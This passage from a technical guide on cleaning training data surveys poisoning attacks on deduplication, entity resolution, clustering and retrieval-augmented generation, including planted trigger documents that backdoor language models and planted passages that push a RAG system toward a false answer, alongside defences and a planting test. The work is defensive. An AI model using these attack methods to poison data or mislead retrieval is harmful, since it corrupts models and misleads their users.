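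Some attacks don't depend on copies. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted shared a trigger phrase, but their other text differed, so hashing whole documents would probably not have matched any of them. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested whether attacks on a code-completion model need near-copies. The original attacks used slightly modified versions of a limited set of programs. When the researchers rebuilt the planted data with almost no near-duplicates, the attack success rate generally fell, but more of the clean prompts led to at least one insecure suggestion. They suspect the drop in success rate came partly from the unusual combinations of functions in the rebuilt programs.

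### When duplicate removal deletes genuine records

When a dataset's owner removes duplicates, whether one person's record stays can depend on what other people submit. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used this dependence to find out whether a particular image was in a training set, in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*.

Developers have used two methods to treat duplicates. Delete-all removes every copy, while keep-one retains a single copy. Delete-all is easier to program, though keep-one may seem more natural.

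To exploit delete-all, the attacker submits a copy of the target image with a wrong label. If the target is in the dataset, the filter removes both images. Otherwise, the copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. The attacker can tell which happened by querying the trained model. In tests on CIFAR-10, this identified 98 percent of the targets that were present, with false alarms on only 0.01 percent of those that were absent. Without duplicate removal, the best attack tested found 6.3 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Under keep-one, an exact copy survived half the time even when the target was present, which made it less useful to the attacker, and the attack found 41 percent.

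Near-copies make keep-one easier to exploit because similarity isn't transitive. If the courier company treated delivery times within 5 minutes of each other as equal, 50 would match 54 and 54 would match 58, but 50 would not match 58. Debenedetti and colleagues exploited this with images. Their filter treated two images as duplicates if their representations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They designed up to eight planted images, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the target but only 0.9², or 0.81, to one another. They call this pattern "hub-and-spoke". Keep-one retains all the planted images if the target is absent, but only one image from the whole set if the target is present, because the target connects them. With eight planted images, the attack found 90 percent of the targets.

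Debenedetti and colleagues measured only privacy leakage, but it is a fairly direct inference that an attacker could use the same mechanism to destroy data. Suppose the attacker knows the lender's 100 genuine records of self-employed people and submits a copy of each with the opposite label. If the lender ignores labels when it looks for duplicates, as the filter in these experiments did, delete-all removes all 100 genuine records along with the copies. Keep-one with a random choice leaves about 50 genuine records and 50 false ones, so the lender can no longer tell whether self-employed applicants repay. If the attacker submits eight near-copies of each genuine record, a random choice keeps the genuine one only one time in nine. The attacker has to know the genuine records, which is unlikely for loan files but easy for public web pages.

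Keeping the copy that arrived first would prevent most of this, provided the lender uses its own log to determine which came first, not a date the contributor supplied. If two copies have different labels, the lender should quarantine both until someone has checked them.

Some text filters cut repeated passages out of documents and leave the rest. Debenedetti and colleagues show that an attacker can choose the repeated passages so that the cut joins the surrounding text into a phrase that was not in any submitted document. A search for suspicious phrases should therefore run again after duplicate removal.

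They still recommend removing duplicates because they consider the privacy risk of keeping them far greater than the risk their attacks create. Models are much more likely to memorise repeated records.

### How one wrong link joins two entities

Grouping can also go wrong because similarity isn't transitive. The simplest method, transitive closure, puts two records in the same entity group whenever a chain of matches connects them. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three records named Sakura Sushi. One is in Portland, one is in Seattle, and the third contains only the name. The third record matches the Portland record with a score of 0.91 and the Seattle record with 0.88, because it has no address or phone number that could conflict with theirs. Transitive closure then merges all three without comparing the Portland and Seattle records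 to each other.

The alternative is to compare each new record with one representative of each group. This stops chains but misses true matches that differ from the representative. Pavani and colleagues propose a compromise called verified merge. Each record first joins the group of its best match. Before merging two groups, the program compares up to three records from each, and one clear contradiction stops the merge.

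They tested the three methods on six datasets. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of merged pairs that are correct) and recall (the share of true pairs found). A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Records | Representative | Transitive closure | Verified merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 864 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora (citations) | 1,879 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
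| Geographic settlements | 3,054 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| DBLP-Scholar (publications) | 66,879 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| MusicBrainz | 193,750 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV | 5,000,000 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

On the two largest datasets, transitive closure chained unrelated records into enormous groups. Pavani and colleagues suggest that closure is safe if precision is already above 0.9, but their own results cast doubt on this. Precision on the settlements data was 0.994 with representatives, and closure still made the result worse.

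The study has no adversary, but an attacker could easily plant a record that joins two entities. Leaving the address and phone number blank would be enough, with no need to forge them. After a merge, a majority vote on the label would give both entities the label of whichever had more records.

Two other rules from the same study make such records less useful. One requires a higher score when a pair has few filled-in fields in common. The other rejects a pair if both records have a value in an identifying field, such as a phone number, and the values clearly differ. Together, the rules raised purity, which measures how free the groups are of records from other entities, from 51.6 to 84.4 percent on the restaurant data. An attacker might exploit the second rule by giving each copy a different phone number so that the copies aren't merged, so the rule is better suited to fields the owner can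 check than to fields contributors fill in freely.

### Language models as matchers

Some newer systems show a language model all the records in an entity group and ask whether a new record belongs there. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, found that the answer depends on how many records the model sees. (The "clusters" in the title are entity groups.)

They used records of French companies that had won public contracts, and determined which records belonged together from official company numbers that the models did not see. For each of 266 companies, they showed a model between one and sixteen correct records, then a new record from either the same company or a different company with a similar name. The model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted the other company's record 4.5 percent of the time after seeing one correct record and 36.8 percent of the time after seeing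 sixteen.

The model also recognised 87.6 percent of true matches, up from 18.4 percent. But it became only slightly better at telling true matches from false ones, so it had mainly become more likely to answer yes. The false match rate rose by between 13.5 and 32.3 percentage points in the six open models tested, and from 0.5 to 24.5 percent in Claude Sonnet 5.

More records mean more chances of a coincidental resemblance, but this explains only part of the rise. If each comparison has an independent 1 percent chance of a false match, at least one of sixteen will give one about 15 percent of the time. When Qwen2.5-32B judged the new record against each of the sixteen members separately, at least one comparison gave a false match in 23.1 percent of cases, well below 36.8 percent. Prompt length wasn't the cause either, because showing the same record sixteen times lowered the false match rate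 to 1.7 percent.

One false merge also makes the next one more likely. Han and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-32B four correct records for one company and then a record from a second company, and the model accepted the last record 30.8 percent of the time. When they replaced one of the four with a different record from the second company, the rate rose to 55.1 percent.

The effect of group size disappeared on Czech and Bulgarian company records, where one record with a full address was usually enough to identify the company. But a record from another company in the group did even more damage there, raising acceptance of that other company's records from 2.4 to 67.5 percent.

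The remedy that worked was using labelled examples to set the minimum score for a match, so that precision stayed as high as when the model saw only the first member of each group. For five of the six models, this found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as showing only the first member, with no detectable loss of precision. Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help, and neither did rechecking members after they had joined a group.

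Han and colleagues studied data with no planted records. Their main finding probably applies to planted records too, because a model treats a wrong member the same way whether it was planted or got in by accident. An attacker who gets one record into a group could then expect to add the next more easily. Where single records are weak evidence of identity, large groups would be the easiest to enter.

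The rates don't carry over to planted records, because the false matches came from companies whose names happened to be similar, whereas an attacker could try many versions of a record and submit the one that scores highest. The threshold keeps precision high for records like those in the labelled sample, but an attacker's records may be nothing like them. It is still worth setting, but if a new record would change the label of a large group, a source other than the contributor should also confirm it.

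### Copies as a warning sign

Repeated records can also be evidence of an attack. In the earlier example, 30 courier contractors each planted one delivery time of 79 minutes among their 33 records, and none of their averages looked suspicious. But across all 1,000 records, chance would produce fewer than one value of exactly 79 on average, so 30 of them from supposedly independent companies suggest coordination.

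In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) developed this idea for federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only updates to a shared model. Nobody else can inspect the records, and one adversary can join as many fake participants, called sybils. In one experiment, ten honest participants each held images of a different digit, while sybils held images of 1s labeled as 7s. One sybil made the model misread 35.9 percent of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2 percent.

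The FoolsGold defence adds up each participant's updates over time and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. Participants whose totals are unusually similar get less influence on the model. The reasoning is that sybils all push the model towards the same goal, while honest participants have different data. FoolsGold can be used without knowing how many sybils there are.

Honest participants can also send similar updates, as two hospitals that serve the same city might. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can create this similarity deliberately. They trained a face classifier with five honest participants and an attacker whose photos showed the person who appeared in most of one honest participant's photos. FoolsGold reduced the influence of both the attacker and that honest participant, much as delete-all can remove a genuine record.

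Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar point out that this approach conflicts with anomaly removal. Most defences against outliers treat similarity as a sign of honesty, while defences against sybils treat it as a sign of collusion. Their method, *ProDiGy* (2025), multiplies two scores, so an update needs a reasonable score on both to count. The first score is high for updates close to most of the others, and the second is low for updates nearly identical to their nearest neighbours. In their tests, this worked better than established defences when participants had very different data. Unlike FoolsGold, it requires an estimate of the number of attackers, who must be a minority.

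Attackers can also make their sybils less alike. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) simulated hospitals training a model to predict patient deaths. FoolsGold stopped sybils that sent similar updates, but not those that varied them. Admitting only participants with a credential from a trusted authority kept out every sybil, even when sybils made up 60 percent of those trying to join. This check did not stop accredited hospitals that flipped their own labels. Checking credentials and then taking the median of the admitted updates for each model parameter withstood both attacks.

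For text, the warning sign is a set of phrases that recur across supposedly separate documents. In *PoisonedParrot*, Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) planted samples that each contained a few consecutive words from a copyrighted passage. The trained model then produced text close to the passage, although the full passage was not in its training data. No sample was a copy of another, but neighbouring samples shared short phrases. For instance, their detector gives a sample a score of 10 if at least ten of its three-word phrases each appear in at least ten other samples.

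Against the stronger versions of the attack, the detector removed over 85 percent of the planted samples and less than 20 percent of the clean ones. In a dataset of 40,000 samples with 2 percent planted, that could mean discarding nearly 8,000 clean samples to remove about 680 planted ones, so the score is better for choosing which samples to review than for deleting them automatically. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect that an attacker could evade the detector by paraphrasing the fragments.

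All of these checks need the copies and their sources. If a cleaning script removes duplicates first and keeps no log, 30 identical records from 30 new accounts become one ordinary-looking record from one account. Before deleting any copies, the script should record how many it found, who supplied each one and when.

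## Running anomaly removal and entity resolution in the same clusters

Anomaly detection and entity resolution both start by finding similar records, so running them separately repeats much of the work. MLClean, a system built by Tae and colleagues, clusters the records once, removes those that fit no cluster, and then looks for duplicates only within the clusters. This saves a lot of time, but it is less clear how well it works when an adversary plants copies or attacks the clustering.

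### How MLClean works

Every record starts with a weight of 1, where the weight is how much the record counts in training. MLClean then works in three steps:

1. Cluster the records and remove those that lie far from every cluster.
2. Within each cluster, compare the records and merge those that describe the same thing. A merged record gets the sum of the original weights.
3. Adjust the weights so that groups such as men and women have the same share of positive labels. This is meant to bring the trained model closer to demographic parity, a fairness standard under which each group receives positive predictions at the same rate.

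In the six-record table, the first step puts the three men in one cluster and the Sallys aged 30 and 40 in another, and removes the Sally aged 300. The second step merges Joe and Joseph into one record with weight 2 and label 0. High earners now make up a third of the men's total weight but half of the women's, so the third step lowers the merged record's weight to 1.

| Record | Gender | Age | Label | Weight after merging | Final weight |
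|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | M | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joe/Joseph | M | 20 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sally | F | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sally | F | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

MLClean also uses the clusters as blocks for entity resolution. Six records form 15 pairs, but MLClean compares only four, three among the men and one among the women.

The fairness step comes last because the earlier steps can change the shares it balances. In the original table, a third of the men and two-thirds of the women have high incomes. Raising John's weight from 1 to 4 would bring the men's share to 4/6, or two-thirds. But if MLClean then removed record 6, the women's share would drop to one half, and MLClean would have to adjust the weights again.

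### What the experiment showed

Tae and colleagues tested MLClean with a linear model on two public datasets, Census Income and German Credit. They planted records from an attack on a linear classifier and duplicated existing records, copying a few of them many times and most of them rarely. They used k-means to cluster the data for anomaly detection.

In the table below, the fairness figure compares how often the model gives a positive prediction to each of two groups (men and women in the census data, older and younger people in the credit data). A value of 1 means equal rates.

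| Steps | Census: accuracy | Census: fairness | Census: seconds | German: accuracy | German: fairness | German: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.048 | – | 0.628 | 0.650 | – |
| Sanitize only | 0.791 | 0.095 | 0.48 | 0.667 | 0.764 | 0.34 |
| Merge duplicates only | 0.719 | 0.048 | 457.45 | 0.585 | 0.718 | 25.82 |
| Reweight only | 0.731 | 0.400 | 0.02 | 0.614 | 1.005 | 0.02 |
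| Reweight, sanitize, merge | 0.786 | 0.375 | 384.76 | 0.662 | 0.831 | 20.11 |
| Sanitize, merge, reweight | 0.780 | 0.684 | 391.64 | 0.657 | 0.874 | 19.30 |
| MLClean | 0.780 | 0.684 | 178.80 | 0.657 | 0.874 | 7.72 |

MLClean has the same accuracy and fairness as running its three steps one after another, but it cuts runtime from 391.64 to 178.80 seconds on the census data and from 19.30 to 7.72 seconds on the credit data.

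The gain in accuracy came mainly from sanitization, which scored slightly higher alone than as part of MLClean. Tae and colleagues write that duplicate removal also improves accuracy, but in their results, duplicate removal alone left accuracy unchanged at 0.719 on the census data and lowered it from 0.628 to 0.585 on the credit data.

The census figures may be unchanged because merging summed the records' weights. One record with weight 3 counts as much in training as three identical records with weight 1, so merging exact copies this way doesn't affect training. For the same reason, it doesn't protect against an adversary who plants the same record many times. The drop on the credit data is harder to explain, but false merges could have caused it.

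*CleanML* (2019), a separate project despite its similar name, also found little benefit from removing duplicates. Removing them helped in 12 of 112 comparisons, hurt in 25 and made no significant difference in 75. The more aggressive of the two matching methods produced more false matches and hurt in 34 percent of its comparisons, while the other hurt in 11 percent. Removing records that were wrongly matched as duplicates can discard useful information.

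Comparing pairs took nearly all of the runtime. Dividing records into k equal clusters cuts the number of pairs about k-fold, so a speed-up of 2.2 to 2.5 suggests that most records were in two or three large clusters. Ordinary blocking, for example by occupation, might have saved as much time.

The experiment also left some harder cases untested. Every sequence sanitized the data before merging, so there is no result for the opposite order. The attack was designed to mislead the classifier, not k-means. Because the duplicates were copies of existing records, k-means would have put them in the same clusters as the originals. Real duplicates often differ from the originals, and an adversary can deliberately introduce differences.

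### Whether to match or remove first

Record 6 would match record 4 in every column if its age had one zero fewer. This near-match is the best evidence in the table that the age is a typo, but MLClean removes record 6 before it looks for duplicates, so it never compares the two. If record 6 described a second woman called Sally, MLClean has deleted a genuine high-income example that someone could have corrected.

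Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CollaborER*, argue for matching first when several datasets describe the same things. If two matched records disagree on a value, at least one must be wrong. In their example, Amazon and Google both list an add-on for the game The Sims 2, and one listing has the manufacturer's name in the title column. Comparing them makes the mistake obvious. Ge and colleagues add that such comparisons are meaningless if the match is wrong. An adversary can cause a wrong match by copying someone's identifying details into a planted record.

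Merging first is risky too. Suppose an adversary planted record 6, and a program merges it with record 4, keeps the age of 30 and adds the weights. The merge hides the tampering and makes Sally's record count twice. High earners then make up two-thirds of the women's weight. Because of the planted record, the fairness step might raise John's weight from 1 to 4 to match that share.

Separating matching from merging, and flagging from deleting, avoids this problem. The program can mark records 4 and 6 as differing only by a zero without merging them, and the detector can flag record 6 without deleting it. A reviewer then has both pieces of evidence and can look for the original form.

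### Six copies of one planted record

Copies create a similar problem for detectors that look for isolated records. Suppose an attacker plants six identical records 8 units from the nearest genuine one. A detector that scores each record by the distance to its fifth nearest neighbour, and removes those scoring above 3, gives all six a score of 0 and keeps them, because each copy's five nearest neighbours are the other copies.

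Now suppose the program first collapses the six copies into one representative. The representative's nearest neighbour is 8 units away, so its fifth nearest is at least that far and it scores at least 8. The program can then remove all six copies together.

If the attacker had placed the copies closer to the genuine data, the representative might pass. Summing the copies' weights would then give the merged record a weight of 6, as much influence as the six copies had separately, while capping the weight at 1 would give it the influence of a single record.

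The cap should apply only to records of the same person or thing. A customer who appears several times in the lender's files should count as one example. Identical records of different people should keep their full weight.

Collapsing copies also fails if an attacker spaces the records too far apart to collapse but close enough to pass the detector. Suppose the program collapses records within 1 unit of each other, and the attacker places each of the six records exactly 2 units from the other five, which is possible with five or more features. None collapse, each scores 2, and all six pass. Collapsing everything within 3 units would catch them, but it would also collapse much of the honest data, because any genuine record that passes the detector has at least five neighbours within 3 units.

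Legitimate duplicates can also get high anomaly scores. If six of the lender's branches each entered the same unusual customer, their records would collapse into one isolated representative. A high score is therefore a reason to quarantine the records rather than delete them immediately. Collapsing also makes dense parts of the data sparser, which raises the scores of genuine records there, so the defender should choose the cut-off after collapsing.

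### Duplicates in different clusters

MLClean's second step assumes that each cluster contains all the candidate duplicates for its records. Ge and colleagues note that many entity resolution methods make the same assumption about blocking. K-means can easily violate this assumption. If two clusters centre on ages 30 and 40, the boundary between them is 35. A customer listed as 34 in one file and 36 in a later one then has records in different clusters, so MLClean never compares them.

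An attacker can exploit this by changing copies just enough that they land in different clusters. With 40 clusters, up to 40 copies could survive, even if matching within each cluster is perfect.

More clusters make entity resolution faster, but they put more duplicates in different clusters and can weaken the anomaly detection. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) used k-means with between 12 and 10,000 clusters to filter out planted recordings. With more clusters, the filter removed a smaller share of the planted recordings, but also fewer genuine ones. This would be expected of any detector that measures the distance to the nearest cluster average, because adding averages leaves fewer records far from all of them.

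One remedy is to put each record in its two nearest clusters when looking for duplicates. A million records in 1,000 equal clusters form about 500 million pairs. Putting each record in two clusters doubles the clusters' average size and raises the number of pairs to about 2 billion, still far fewer than the 500 billion in the whole dataset. This catches duplicates near a boundary but not those that differ a lot, such as Sally's two records with ages of 30 and 300. Finding those requires a second pass that groups records by something else, such as name and postcode. The search for near-copies should ignore the clusters, and MinHash makes this practical for text.

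### Attacks on the clustering

An attacker can also distort the clusters. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) describes two kinds of attack, one that disrupts the grouping of everyone's records and one that hides the attacker's records in an existing cluster.

They tested both on single-linkage clustering, which measures the distance between two clusters by their closest members. A record planted between two clusters can act as a bridge. Suppose two clusters are 8 units apart, and neighbours within each are up to 5 units apart. Breaking every link longer than 6 units separates the clusters correctly. But a record planted halfway between them replaces the gap of 8 with two links of 4. The algorithm must then break links of 4 units to separate the clusters, which also breaks up the genuine clusters wherever neighbours are 4 to 5 units apart.

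A few well-placed records greatly increased the number of clusters in two datasets. In a set of 475 malware samples, adding 5 percent poisoned samples raised the number from about 9 to between 20 and 25. In a set of 990 images of the digits 0, 1 and 6, controlling 0.2 percent of the data raised it from 3 to 100, the most the test allowed. Records placed at random had no such effect on either dataset, because each formed its own cluster.

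In the hiding attack, Biggio and colleagues altered 100 images of the digit 3 to make them more like 6s. With moderate changes, the 3s joined the cluster of 6s while still looking like 3s. With larger changes, some 3s separated again because the images that had connected them to the 6s had moved too close to the 6s to do so.

These were worst-case tests in which the attacker knew the data and the algorithm. Biggio and colleagues suggested that methods based on averages, such as k-means, might resist poisoning better, though not necessarily attacks that rely on hiding.

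Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Sonic*, provide some support for this. They altered some records in a dataset and compared the clusters before and after. In the table below, 1 means the grouping stayed the same and 0 means the new grouping is unrelated to the old one. In the 10 percent columns, the attacker could also make larger changes to each record.

| Method | Digits, 1% altered | Digits, 10% altered | News posts, 5% altered | News posts, 10% altered |
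|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ward linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The first three methods build clusters from chains of neighbours, so a few bridges can connect large groups. The other three compare whole clusters, using the distance between their furthest members (complete linkage), the average distance between their members (average linkage) or the increase in spread from merging them (Ward linkage). The attacks did much less damage to these three, but Villani and colleagues had designed the attacks against HDBSCAN, and one designed for Ward linkage might have damaged it more.

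*A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) tests such methods against an attacker who doesn't know which clustering method the defender uses. The attacker can only submit altered data and observe the resulting clusters, and did so 110 times in these tests. The attack substantially worsened the results of Ward linkage, k-means and spectral clustering, which groups records using a network of their similarities. It also worked when the defender ran k-means 20 times and kept the best result. Methods based on averages are still a better choice than single linkage, but they can't be relied on against an adaptive attacker.

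Clustering models that learn their own representation of the data can also be backdoored. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes an attack that plants images with triggers in the training data of such a model. When 10 percent of the training images were planted, the model correctly grouped 88.4 percent of clean images from one dataset, but only 73.3 percent of images with a trigger. Its accuracy on clean images hardly varied with the share of planted data, so testing on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor. A defender should therefore avoid learning the representation from the same data that needs sanitizing.

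None of these studies ran entity resolution on the damaged clusters. Fragmented clusters would probably separate duplicates, and joined clusters would probably require more comparisons and create more chances of a false merge. Small fragments may also look like anomalies, so the detector could remove genuine records.

All the attacks depend on the attacker controlling the features used for clustering. The lender could cluster on details that an applicant can't easily invent, such as verified employment, bank transactions or the time its own server received the application. For images and text, a representation from a model trained on other data is harder to distort. But an attacker with access to that model can still search for inputs that land in a chosen cluster.

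### Suspecting dense groups

Most detectors flag isolated records, and attackers respond by planting records close together. A defender can therefore treat a dense group of records as a warning sign. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages relevant to a question and a language model uses them to write the answer. An attacker might plant five passages that all support the same false answer.

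GuardRAG works as follows:

1. Retrieve ten passages instead of the usual five.
2. Remove near-copies, defined as passages whose representations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, and keep the one that ranks highest.
3. Cluster the remaining passages.
4. Give each cluster of three or more passages a suspicion score and remove the cluster with the highest score.

The score is

relevance × log(size + 1) / average distance from the cluster's centre,

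so large, tight clusters that closely match the question get the highest scores. For example, with a relevance of 0.8, five passages at an average distance of 0.25 score about 5.7. Three passages at an average distance of 0.4 score about 2.8.

To decide how close passages must be to form a cluster, GuardRAG computes each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap. One test question was what a football statistics body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Five planted passages contained the wrong answer, "World's Best Defender", instead of "World's Best Goalkeeper". Each planted passage was within 0.37 of its nearest neighbour, while the others were at least 0.61 from theirs. GuardRAG set the limit in the middle of this gap, so only the planted passages formed a cluster, which it removed.

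In 896 of 900 test cases, the planted passages were closer to each other than to the genuine ones, and in 862 they all fell into one cluster.

The table below shows how often the attacker's false answer appeared when there were five planted passages per question.

| Language model | Question set | No defence | GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 40% | 0% |
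| GPT-4o | MS MARCO | 23% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B | HotpotQA | 77% | 6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Natural Questions | 80% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B | MS MARCO | 87% | 8% |

Jiao and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to keep their passages from forming one dense cluster. Splitting the passages into groups of three and two didn't help much, and the false answer still appeared only 6 percent of the time. An attacker who knew the defence and chose passages further apart succeeded 23 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent without GuardRAG.

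Honest sources that agree with each other can look like an attack. When Jiao and colleagues added near-identical copies of correct passages to clean search results, accuracy stayed at 90 percent because GuardRAG removed the copies before clustering. When they added paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72 percent because the paraphrases were too different to count as copies but similar enough to form a dense cluster.

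Another test question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages placed it in Montgomery County and four genuine ones placed it in Lehigh County. All nine formed a single cluster, which GuardRAG removed, leaving only a page of apartment listings. This eliminated all the evidence for the correct answer, though the model still answered correctly, perhaps from its training.

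GuardRAG could also miss an attacker who plants five near-identical passages. The second step would reduce them to one, which is too few for the fourth step to remove. That passage would still reach the language model, though it would probably do less harm than five. Liu and colleagues found that one of their attacks on questions about images became much weaker when duplicate removal left a single copy. If GuardRAG counted the copies it removed, it could treat five copies from new sources as a warning.

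Density is a weaker sign of poisoning in training data than in ten search results. Most of the courier company's genuine delivery times are close to 50 minutes, so removing the largest, tightest cluster would remove the ordinary deliveries. Treating a dense group as suspicious requires other evidence, such as a single source, a burst of submissions or labels that conflict with those of similar records.

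### A combined procedure

The following procedure combines these findings. Its individual steps have some support from separate studies or the examples above, but the procedure as a whole is untested.

1. **Cluster** the records on features that are hard to forge, using a method based on averages. For matching, put each record in its two nearest clusters.
2. **Collapse near-copies** across the whole dataset into representatives, for scoring only. Keep all the copies, with their number and sources.
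3. **Score the representatives** and flag those above the cut-off. Check whether a flagged record would match another one if it had one fewer typing error.
4. **Check groups** for unusual size, tightness, shared sources and conflicting labels.
5. **Merge** records only if they match the representative of an entity group. Don't join two groups because a third record matches both.
6. **Cap** the weight of each merged record at 1, then reweight for fairness.
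7. **Quarantine** suspicious records and log every decision, including merges.

| Step | What it guards against | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster on hard-to-forge features | Bridges, and copies moved to another cluster | Records from an attacker who controls many verified accounts |
| Collapse near-copies | Copies that make each other look normal | Reworded copies, and copies spaced just far enough apart |
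| Score representatives | Isolated planted records | Records just inside the cut-off |
| Check groups | Dense groups with a common source or conflicting labels | Groups spread over many accounts and submitted slowly |
| Merge against a representative | Chains that join different people | A planted record that copies the representative's identifying details |
| Cap merged weights | Extra influence from repeating a record | Many invented people, each with a weight of 1 |
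| Quarantine and log | Lost evidence and irreversible mistakes | Planted records that a reviewer wrongly approves |

The representative in the fifth step should come from a trusted source, or at least be the earliest record in the owner's log. Otherwise an attacker could plant a record that becomes the representative and gets other records matched to it. But comparing with only one record per group misses many true matches. Han and colleagues had a language model sort 2,572 company records into entity groups. It found 14 percent of the true pairs when given only the first record of each group and 32 percent when given up to sixteen, with almost the same precision. If the data comes only from trusted staff, the lender may reasonably compare with more records per group to find more matches.

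The fairness step can undo the cap. In the original six-record table, it could raise the weight of John's record from 1 to 4. If an adversary had planted that record, it would then count four times. Someone should therefore check any record whose weight rises well above 1, especially in small groups with few positive labels.

The procedure merges Joe and Joseph, two of the six records, into one record with weight 1. It flags record 6 for its age, notes the near-match with record 4, and quarantines record 6 until someone checks the original form. Until then, the training data is the same as MLClean's, with four records of weight 1. If the form shows that record 6 describes a different Sally, aged 30, the lender can correct the age and restore the record. Two of the three women would then have high incomes, and raising John's weight to 2 would give the men the same share.

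Reworded poisoned documents remain hard to catch. Deduplication would probably not merge documents like the 250 that Souly and colleagues planted as near-duplicates, and they might not form a dense group either. A search for shared phrases is more likely to find them.

Invented people are just as difficult to detect. If the lender's 120 planted defaulters each had a separate account and a different name, age and income, none would be copies and each would look like an ordinary applicant. The group check would show conflicting labels among the self-employed, but an honest group with mixed results could look the same. The lender would need evidence from outside the table, such as bank records, to discover that those 120 loans never existed.

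## Measuring what the cleaning lets through

The combined procedure may leave planted records in the data, and its log covers only the ones it caught. Data cleaners usually judge their work by counting the remaining faults and checking whether a model trained on the cleaned data does better on records set aside for testing. Both results can improve even if every planted record remains.

In the lender's data, 300 planted defaults led a label-checking tool to flag the 100 genuine records of self-employed people who repaid. If the lender deletes those 100 records, no conflicting labels remain in this group. If it then sets aside a fifth of the table for testing, the test set contains about 60 of the planted records and none of the genuine ones. A model that predicts default for every self-employed applicant gets all 60 right. The lender now has fewer conflicting labels and higher test accuracy,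 but it will refuse loans to every self-employed applicant, even though this group repays.

Test records from a trusted source would reveal this mistake, but they would reveal a backdoor only if some of them happened to contain the trigger. A more direct test is to plant some harmless records and count how many get through the cleaning.

### A planting test

The test has five steps:

1. Copy the dataset and the cleaning pipeline into a sandbox, a closed environment from which no data or model can reach real users.
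2. Add test records to the copy. Keep the list of them outside the dataset, where no cleaning step can read it.
3. Run the pipeline with its usual settings and count the test records that survive.
4. Count the honest records that the pipeline removed, separately for each subgroup.
5. Train models on the result and test them for the behaviour that the threat statement describes.

The test records only need to imitate an attack. In a text dataset, they might pair a made-up phrase with a harmless sentence about the weather. If the trained model produces that sentence whenever it sees the phrase, a harmful backdoor of the same form would probably have worked too.

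Someone who knows the cleaning rules should write some of the test records, see which ones survive, and try again. A test with only old attacks would have made the detectors that Koh and colleagues defeated look much safer than they were.

Suppose the lender plants four batches in a copy of its 2,000 genuine records, with these results:

| Test records | Planted | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible ages | 50 | 0 |
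| Exact copies of one record | 50 | 0 |
| Near-copies with changed details | 50 | 19 |
| Ordinary-looking invented applicants | 50 | 47 |

The average survival rate is 33 percent, but it depends on how many records of each kind the lender chose to plant. An adversary who knows the pipeline would plant only invented applicants, so the lender should plan for a survival rate of 94 percent. If the limit in the threat statement is 50 added records, about 47 would survive alongside the 100 genuine records of self-employed people who repaid, and the genuine records would still be the majority. If the limit is 130, about 122 would survive and outnumber the genuine ones.

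Despite the two zeros, the true survival rates could still be above zero. When none of n test records survive, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, or 6 percent for 50 records.

A planted record counts as having survived if the pipeline corrected a typo in it but kept its label. It also survived, in effect, if the pipeline merged it into another record and the merge changed that record's label or weight.

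The same run also shows how many genuine records the cleaning removes, which the lender should again count by subgroup. Removing 60 of the 2,000 is a loss of only 3 percent, but if 35 of those 60 describe self-employed people, that group has lost 35 percent of its 100 records.

For the last step, the lender trains one model on the cleaned data without any test records and another on the cleaned data with the test records that survived cleaning. It also trains a model on the uncleaned data with all the test records, to check that they can cause the feared behaviour. If they can't, a good result after cleaning doesn't show that the cleaning worked. Each model should train on the full dataset, since training on only part of it can make a backdoor look weak. Several runs with different random seeds help separate a real effect from chance.

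A bad result proves that the pipeline has a gap, but a good result applies only to the kinds of record that someone thought to plant. The test also can't find records that a real adversary has already planted.

### How Olmo 3 cleans web text

It is hard to measure what cleaning lets through in web text for language models because nobody can read more than a tiny part of the text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of an open family of language models prepared their web text, most of which came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

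| Step | Removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw collection | – | 252.6 billion |
| Simple filters | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | 67% of documents | 12.8 billion |
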